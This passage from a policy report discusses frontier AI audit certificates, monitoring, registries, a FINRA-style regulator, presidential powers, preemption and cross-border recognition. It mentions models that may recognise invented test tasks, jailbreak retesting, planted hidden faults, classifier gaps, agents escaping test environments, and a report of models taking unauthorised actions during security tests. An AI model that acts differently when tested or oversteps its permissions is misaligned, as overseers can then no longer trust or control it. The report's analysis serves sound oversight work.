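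These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in showing that its voluntary agreements worked. Readers also can't learn from them what the testers missed. But the faults are hard to dispute, because the testers could demonstrate them and the company had to change something before the demonstrations stopped working. Those changes would have made users safer even if no certificate had followed.

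Passing a retest after a fix doesn't justify a certificate if the tester only repeats the old attacks. Suppose a tester finds 12 ways past the safeguards of Colossus 8, and Colossus blocks all 12. The model will pass if the tester tries the same 12 again, but a 13th may work just as well. The retest needs new attacks, preferably from people who haven't seen the first set. If they also find a dozen in a week, Colossus has probably blocked the individual attacks without fixing the weakness behind them.

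### Claims that a certificate can support

A certificate is most convincing when it covers a narrow claim that the auditor could actually have found to be false.

| Claim | What would support it | What could make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 8 solved 44 of 50 hacking exercises in August | The test logs | Nothing, since it is about August |
| Ten experts failed to get past its safeguards in three weeks | The experts' records and a description of their access | Also nothing, but a new jailbreak could make it irrelevant |
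| It can't break into a well-defended network | Low scores after skilled testers tried hard to raise them | Better tools, fine-tuning, many copies working together |
| Colossus followed its own release rules | Release records and interviews | The next release |
| It will never attack anyone or deceive its users | No existing test | |

The public would most like to see the last claim. An auditor who can't support it should report what the tests did show and how likely they were to catch a dangerous model. Researchers could estimate that likelihood by training several models to have hidden faults, mixing them with ordinary ones, and counting how many of the faulty models the auditor catches. If the auditor caught 8 out of 10, readers would have some basis for the 80% in the worked example, though planted faults may be easier to find than unintended ones.

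Certificates work much better for the hiring programs that NTIA had in mind. If an auditor runs 1,000 pairs of invented applications through a program, the measured gap between men and women should be within about four or five percentage points of the true gap for applications like those. With 10,000 pairs, it should be within about one and a half points. Bias of this kind appears in ordinary use, so the auditor doesn't have to search for one request in 47,000. A simple scoring program also can't detect that it is being tested. The result could still mislead an employer whose applicants are very different from the invented ones, as some of New York's audits may have done.

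### Expiry dates, retesting and monitoring

An expiry date limits how long people rely on a test result that has become wrong, though it doesn't make the original test more accurate. Suppose someone finds a new way to make Colossus 8 dangerous at a random time during the life of its certificate, and nobody tells the auditor. Customers would go on trusting the model for an average of six months with a 12-month certificate, or six weeks with a three-month one. Conditions that end the certificate early, like the one in Harrow's sample entry, would shorten this further.

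Retesting adds more if the auditor changes the method. In the worked example, 1.2% of the models that pass one good test are dangerous. If all of those models take a second test that is equally good and fully independent, the dangerous share among those that pass both drops to about 0.3%. If the second test misses the same dangerous models as the first, the share rises slightly, because false alarms remove some of the safe models. A model that recognises one set of invented tasks may well recognise another, so a sensible second test would examine something different, such as the model's internal workings or records of its use inside the company.

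Monitoring after release can find behaviour that is too rare to show up in tests. Behaviour that occurs once in a million uses has only about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 test runs. With five million uses a day, it would happen about five times a day, and a good monitor could soon find it. Monitoring can also justify more confidence, as it did when METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 because of later evidence.

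But monitors need testing as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed that the company's classifiers, the programs that look for dangerous requests, had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. An auditor could check for such gaps by regularly sending the monitor harmless requests that it should flag. Those checks would have found this gap in perhaps a week or two.

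None of this works for the Commons model, because nobody can monitor or recall it once people have downloaded it. The auditor's judgment on release day has to remain valid for as long as anyone keeps the weights, so the auditor should base it on what the model can do after determined fine-tuning.

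## Who would run the registry and the review, and by what legal power

Attacking models in new ways and checking developers' monitors require skilled people with access to the models. Congress has not decided who should employ them. The candidates are existing agencies, a new agency, the states, and a private body that the AI industry would fund.

### The candidates

| Candidate | Expertise | Independence | Openness | Capacity |
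|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Already tests frontier models | Part of the Commerce Department, which promotes business | Discloses little about unreleased models | About $15 million a year |
| Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Would rely on licensed IVOs | The Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment | Public list of developers; companies publish their audits | Developers pay for most of the work |
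| NSA | Some of the government's best hackers | Wants powerful models for its own use | Secret by habit | Large |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons and supercomputing | Sells no AI, but answers to the president | Much of its weapons work is classified | National laboratories with their own supercomputers |
| New agency | Would have to hire it | The president could fire its head | Whatever Congress requires | Could take years to set up |
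| States | Few specialists | Free of the president, but open to local lobbying | State public records laws | Small, though Illinois can charge developers |
| FINRA-style body | Could match industry pay | Its board wouldn't answer to the president, but industry would fund it | Private, so federal records law wouldn't normally apply | Depends on the fee |

A new agency would once have been more independent, because Congress could bar the president from firing its leaders over a disagreement. The Supreme Court largely ended that protection in June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Gadinis writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. If a new AI commission refused to clear a model from one of the president's donors, the president could fire the commissioners.

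*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) concludes that Congress should choose an agency for its expertise. The Energy Department has little experience as a regulator, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the stock markets, can't test a model for biological threats. Thomas would build on CAISI by moving its testing staff out of NIST into a new office elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

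The FRONTIER Act would also put the Commerce Department in charge, but it would split the power between two officials. The Under Secretary would write the rules and license the IVOs, while the Secretary would decide whether to suspend a model. The Under Secretary would therefore know the evidence best but have to persuade the Secretary, a political superior, to act on it.

Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, has argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported. That is a good reason not to let the NSA make the final decision. A civilian reviewer could still use the skills of the NSA's testers, because CAISI can borrow them, as it already borrows experts from other agencies.

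### A private regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that polices American stockbrokers under SEC supervision. It writes rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, and its members fund it through fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

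Suppose a broker talks retired customers into risky investments to earn higher commissions. FINRA can fine her or bar her from the business. She can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Her firm can't avoid FINRA's authority by resigning, because most firms that trade securities for the public have to belong.

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in Lawfare, a legal website, in April 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Fortune. David Sacks, who usually opposes anything resembling a licence, preferred it to direct government regulation. The table compares FINRA with both plans.

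| | FINRA | Hassabis | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Brokerage firms | Developers whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks | At first, developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations |
| Who pays | Members | Mostly the industry | Companies that supply computing power |
| Board | 12 public members, 10 from industry | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Two or three more independent members than industry ones |
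| Supervisor | SEC | Federal government, agency unspecified | A new office built from CAISI |
| Before release | Doesn't approve most investments before sale | Review of up to 30 days, voluntary at first | Models must pass safety tests, even for internal use |

Hassabis would let the body choose the benchmarks that decide which companies it regulates. Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold for regulation, because established companies could otherwise set it to suit themselves. Thomas's approach is safer, because if Colossus had influence over the benchmarks, it could push for ones that would bring Lockpick under regulation just as Lockpick was about to launch a competing product.

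Thomas would also let the supervisor ask the industry body to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the proposal was inadequate. If agents kept escaping from test environments, for example, the supervisor could give the body 90 days to propose a containment rule. Companies would have a reason to propose a serious rule, since they would rather write it themselves.

Thomas's method for choosing independent board members is weaker. Each candidate would need separate majorities of the industry and independent members. On a board like FINRA's, six industry members could therefore keep out every critic of the industry. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that an independent majority can also drift towards industry as its members acquire new interests. Letting the industry comment on candidates without voting on them would be better.

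FINRA also has thousands of member firms, while an AI body might have fewer than ten. Its budget and supply of experts could therefore depend far more on a single large developer than FINRA's depend on any one broker. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) uses the history of financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

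Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body modeled on FINRA, which the White House was reviewing in July. Claims Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear who would fund the body or what role the SEC would play. Officials later circulated a draft executive order to create it, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the effort had stalled. On September 14, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

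### Whether a private body can hold that power

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how people with significant federal power must be appointed, for example by Senate confirmation, and FINRA's officials enforce federal law without going through that process. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made the same argument to the court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

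Defenders of FINRA reply that the government keeps control, because the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Courts have long accepted private bodies that work under an agency, but they have set limits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that wanted to block Colossus's launch might likewise have to wait for its supervising agency to review the decision, at least if blocking the launch threatened the company's survival.

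This creates a dilemma for Thomas, who values the private board because the president can't fire its members. The more freely the board acts, the stronger Morgan's objection becomes. If the supervisor can veto board members, rewrite rules and reverse decisions, the plan is easier to defend in court, but the president controls the supervisor. A private board would therefore slow political interference more than prevent it.

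Gadinis proposes a private body with less power, which would write standards for outside auditors to apply. The proposal follows the example of international accounting. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, and in 2001 it became a full-time board whose members had to give up their ties to accounting firms. Securities regulators gained a veto over appointments in 2009. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, though the United States uses standards from a similar American board.

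A body that only wrote standards would probably raise fewer constitutional problems, since it wouldn't punish anyone. It would also fill a serious gap, because Illinois will require audits before anyone has agreed on detailed criteria for them. But another body would still need the power to stop a dangerous release.

### One body or two

Putting the registry and the review in one office has some advantages. Reviewers could read Colossus's past audits before testing its next model and see which problems it had promised to fix. They could also refuse to start testing until Colossus's last audit was on file.

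However, the office would then publish evidence of its own mistakes. If it cleared a model in March and an auditor found a critical fault in May, its staff might be tempted to accept excessive redactions or delay the entry. The two jobs also call for different habits, since reviewers handle secrets and a registry is supposed to make audit findings public.

The Secure AI Act separates the registry from the review by giving the NSA early access to models and having NIST run a public registry of models. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary both keep the list of developers and license IVOs. The Under Secretary might then hesitate to publicise the failures of an IVO that the same office had licensed.

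Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom were senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, suggest dividing the work further. One group would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, another would build shared testing tools, and others would evaluate the models. This would let AI companies pay for the tools without industry money influencing the standards.

NIST seems the best agency to run an audit registry, because it isn't a regulator and has no approvals to defend. But it is part of the Commerce Department, so the law should make publication automatic on a fixed date. Reviewers could have full access to the registry without controlling it.

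### Paying for the reviews

If six developers each release four frontier models a year and each review takes 30 days, reviewers will handle an average of two models at a time, and perhaps four or five when launches coincide.

If CAISI spent all of its $15 million on reviewing the 24 models, it would have $625,000 for each, about the price of the most limited kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe. The $100 million that Sexton recommends would provide about $4.2 million per model, enough for a serious examination.

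Salaries are a large part of the problem. Thomas estimates that a very good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget would pay for 15 such engineers, with nothing left for computers. Federal pay rules also don't allow such salaries. Some experts accept less for public service, but an agency can't count on finding enough of them. A private body could pay the market rate, which is one of the better arguments for the FINRA model.

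There are three main ways to raise the money:

- *Taxes.* Congress could simply give CAISI more. This keeps developers' money out of the review, but a later Congress could cut the budget.
- *Fees on developers.* Drug companies have helped pay for FDA reviews since 1992. Six developers sharing $100 million equally would owe about $17 million each, or less than 0.06% of what Colossus spends on AI in a year. An equal share could ruin Lockpick, so the fee should depend on size.
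- *A levy on computing power.* Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million from $100 billion of spending. It would also collect money from foreign and open models that run on American computers. But a university modelling the climate would pay too, unless Congress exempted it.

A fee based on size, set by Congress and collected by the Treasury, seems the fairest. No developer could threaten to withhold it after a bad review. Nguyen and colleagues would also tie funding to access in multi-year agreements, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

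The registry would cost far less than the reviews, but it would still need people who understand audits. This need was clear in New York City, where staff missed violations.

### What the president can order without Congress

A month before the June executive order, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the president probably could not force developers to submit models for review. They considered three laws:

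- *The Defense Production Act.* This 1950 law helps the government obtain what it needs for national defence. One part lets the president put defence contracts ahead of other customers, and another supports the production of critical materials with loans and grants. A third part allows officials to gather information about industry. President Biden relied on the Act for his rules on AI testing, but Ball and Frazier think the power to gather information is for finding weak points in supply chains, by inspecting a company's books for example. Handing over an entire model is a poor fit.
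- *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act.* It lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Ball and Frazier think courts would reject the stretched reading needed to review American companies' products.
- *The Communications Act of 1934.* It gives the president some wartime powers over communications networks, and they dismiss it for the same reason.

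The best reply is that the Defense Production Act is very broadly worded and presidents have used it for many purposes. A model that can break into defence contractors' networks is also obviously connected to national defence. A court might therefore uphold a narrow demand for test results. A standing rule requiring review of every frontier model looks much harder to defend, because Congress could have passed one and hasn't.

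Ball and Frazier favoured voluntary testing by CAISI two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found a serious danger, it could alert CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks. If a major incident seemed imminent, CISA could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help hospitals and local governments fix their systems.

Thomas thinks the Defense Production Act could also help developers start a FINRA-style body before Congress acts. The act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies, including agreements that might otherwise break antitrust law. Congress would still have to pass a law to make membership compulsory.

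### Export controls and government contracts

Ball and Frazier's list left out export controls, the power officials used against Anthropic five weeks later. These controls cover foreigners inside the United States as well as those abroad.

Export controls can block a model's export, but they don't directly oblige a developer to hand the model over for testing, so officials would have to use the ban as leverage. The controls also generally exclude software that anyone can freely download, so they would be of little use once Commons had posted its weights. A developer that sold only to verified Americans could avoid most of the controls, but it would lose its foreign customers and might have to keep its own foreign engineers away from the model.

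Challenging the controls in court is difficult because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual review of agency actions. Colossus would probably have to show that officials had exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. The restrictions on Anthropic ended through informal negotiations, according to Thomas, so the episode didn't settle the limits of the power.

The government has more freedom over what it buys. Thomas suggests that agencies could buy only from developers that meet standards approved by CAISI. Colossus might comply to keep its Pentagon contracts, but a firm with no government customers could ignore the condition. Even a large company can survive without Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon was still blacklisting Anthropic in May, according to a CNBC report that Sexton cites, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June.

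### Whether blocking a release restrains speech

American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that stop speech before it reaches anyone. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's warnings about national security. Blocking a model's release would raise the same objection if the release counts as speech.

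Colossus's best precedent would be *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Export rules required a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption software. A federal appeals panel found the rules an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants couldn't count on a quick court ruling. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. But in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

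Colossus could add that its model produces text for millions of readers, and that officials who control its release could demand changes to that text. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warns that a government might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and end by asking why a model disagrees with federal policy. China's filing system makes this worry more than hypothetical.

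The government would answer that it is regulating what the model does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program that unlocked DVDs as speech but still upheld a ban on distributing it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could make the same argument about a model that breaks into a power company's network. The judges in *Bernstein* emphasised that programmers can read source code to learn how a method works, but nobody can read a model's weights that way. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

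The government would probably win in court if it blocked a model only for measured hacking skills, under published criteria and with quick access to a judge, but it would probably lose if the criteria covered opinions in the model's output. Blocking the release of open weights is a closer case than blocking a paid service, because posting weights for everyone looks more like publishing.

The review's procedures could decide a close court case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt court ruling. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders have deadlines and put the burden on the Secretary, but Colossus would have to sue. A review with no time limit, which the Hawley–Blumenthal bill seems to allow, would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

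### Federal law and state audits

Developers would prefer one audit to several. If ten states each required their own, Colossus could face ten sets of criteria for the same model, and auditors, who are already scarce, would spend their time repeating work. The argument for state laws is that no federal audit requirement exists yet, and an administration could choose not to enforce a future one. *Slaughter* strengthens this argument, because the president now has more control over whoever enforces federal law.

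The administration has tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

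EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law. The commission's argument is somewhat better, since a valid federal rule can override a conflicting state law, but a policy statement is a weak substitute for a rule. The courts have not settled the matter. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a milder one in May before any court ruled.

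Congress clearly can override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's draft in June would have done so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, they proposed a narrower override in their FRONTIER Act, with no such time limit. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting concerning catastrophic risk. States could still regulate hospitals or employers that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. A Senate draft in September combined an override with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

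Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. About two weeks later, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. If that became law, Illinois's audits might go ahead after all.

It could be hard to tell which law is stricter. Illinois would check whether Colossus had followed the state's safety rules as well as its own framework, so its audit would be broader than the federal compliance audit. But the federal auditor would have clearer rights to interview staff and examine systems. Colossus could therefore argue that the Illinois law is weaker, and Illinois could disagree. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by comparing the laws one requirement at a time. One auditor could then apply the stricter version of each requirement and file a single report with both governments.

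The elections made a federal law more likely. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. According to *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026), John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, had already supported guardrails for frontier models, while Trump saw no role for Congress. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need many Republican votes.

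This makes floor preemption hard to negotiate. A federal law mainly offers the White House and many developers relief from state rules, and a floor would give them much less of it. Trahan may have to give up some of the floor's protection for state rules to get compulsory audits or a stronger review.

### Recognition across borders

A developer that sells worldwide could also face a separate review in every country. Thomas favours an idea from Google, in which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals. Colossus would go through one review in the United States, and Britain would accept the result.

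Britain would have to trust that result. Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept the judgment of an American body funded by the industry, so they would reserve seats for allied governments. Trust is harder still because the White House won't publish the American framework, which leaves British officials unable to judge what a pass means.

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models. On the same day, however, Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to the outside group that had investigated OpenAI's agents.

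Semafor gave no reason for the refusal. Britain's AI Security Institute had recently reported 19 unauthorised actions by models during its own cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Nolan. There is no evidence that worries about the safety of such tests or the publicity influenced Anthropic, though a developer might reasonably have them. Britain couldn't compel the company to take part, but the European Commission can now demand access to a model on the EU market.

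Countries could start by sharing evidence rather than accepting each other's approvals. If American testers sent British officials their methods, their results and any limits on their access to the model, the officials could repeat the tests they doubted and reach their own decision. Evidence about hacking skills would be the hardest to share because the most useful details may be classified.
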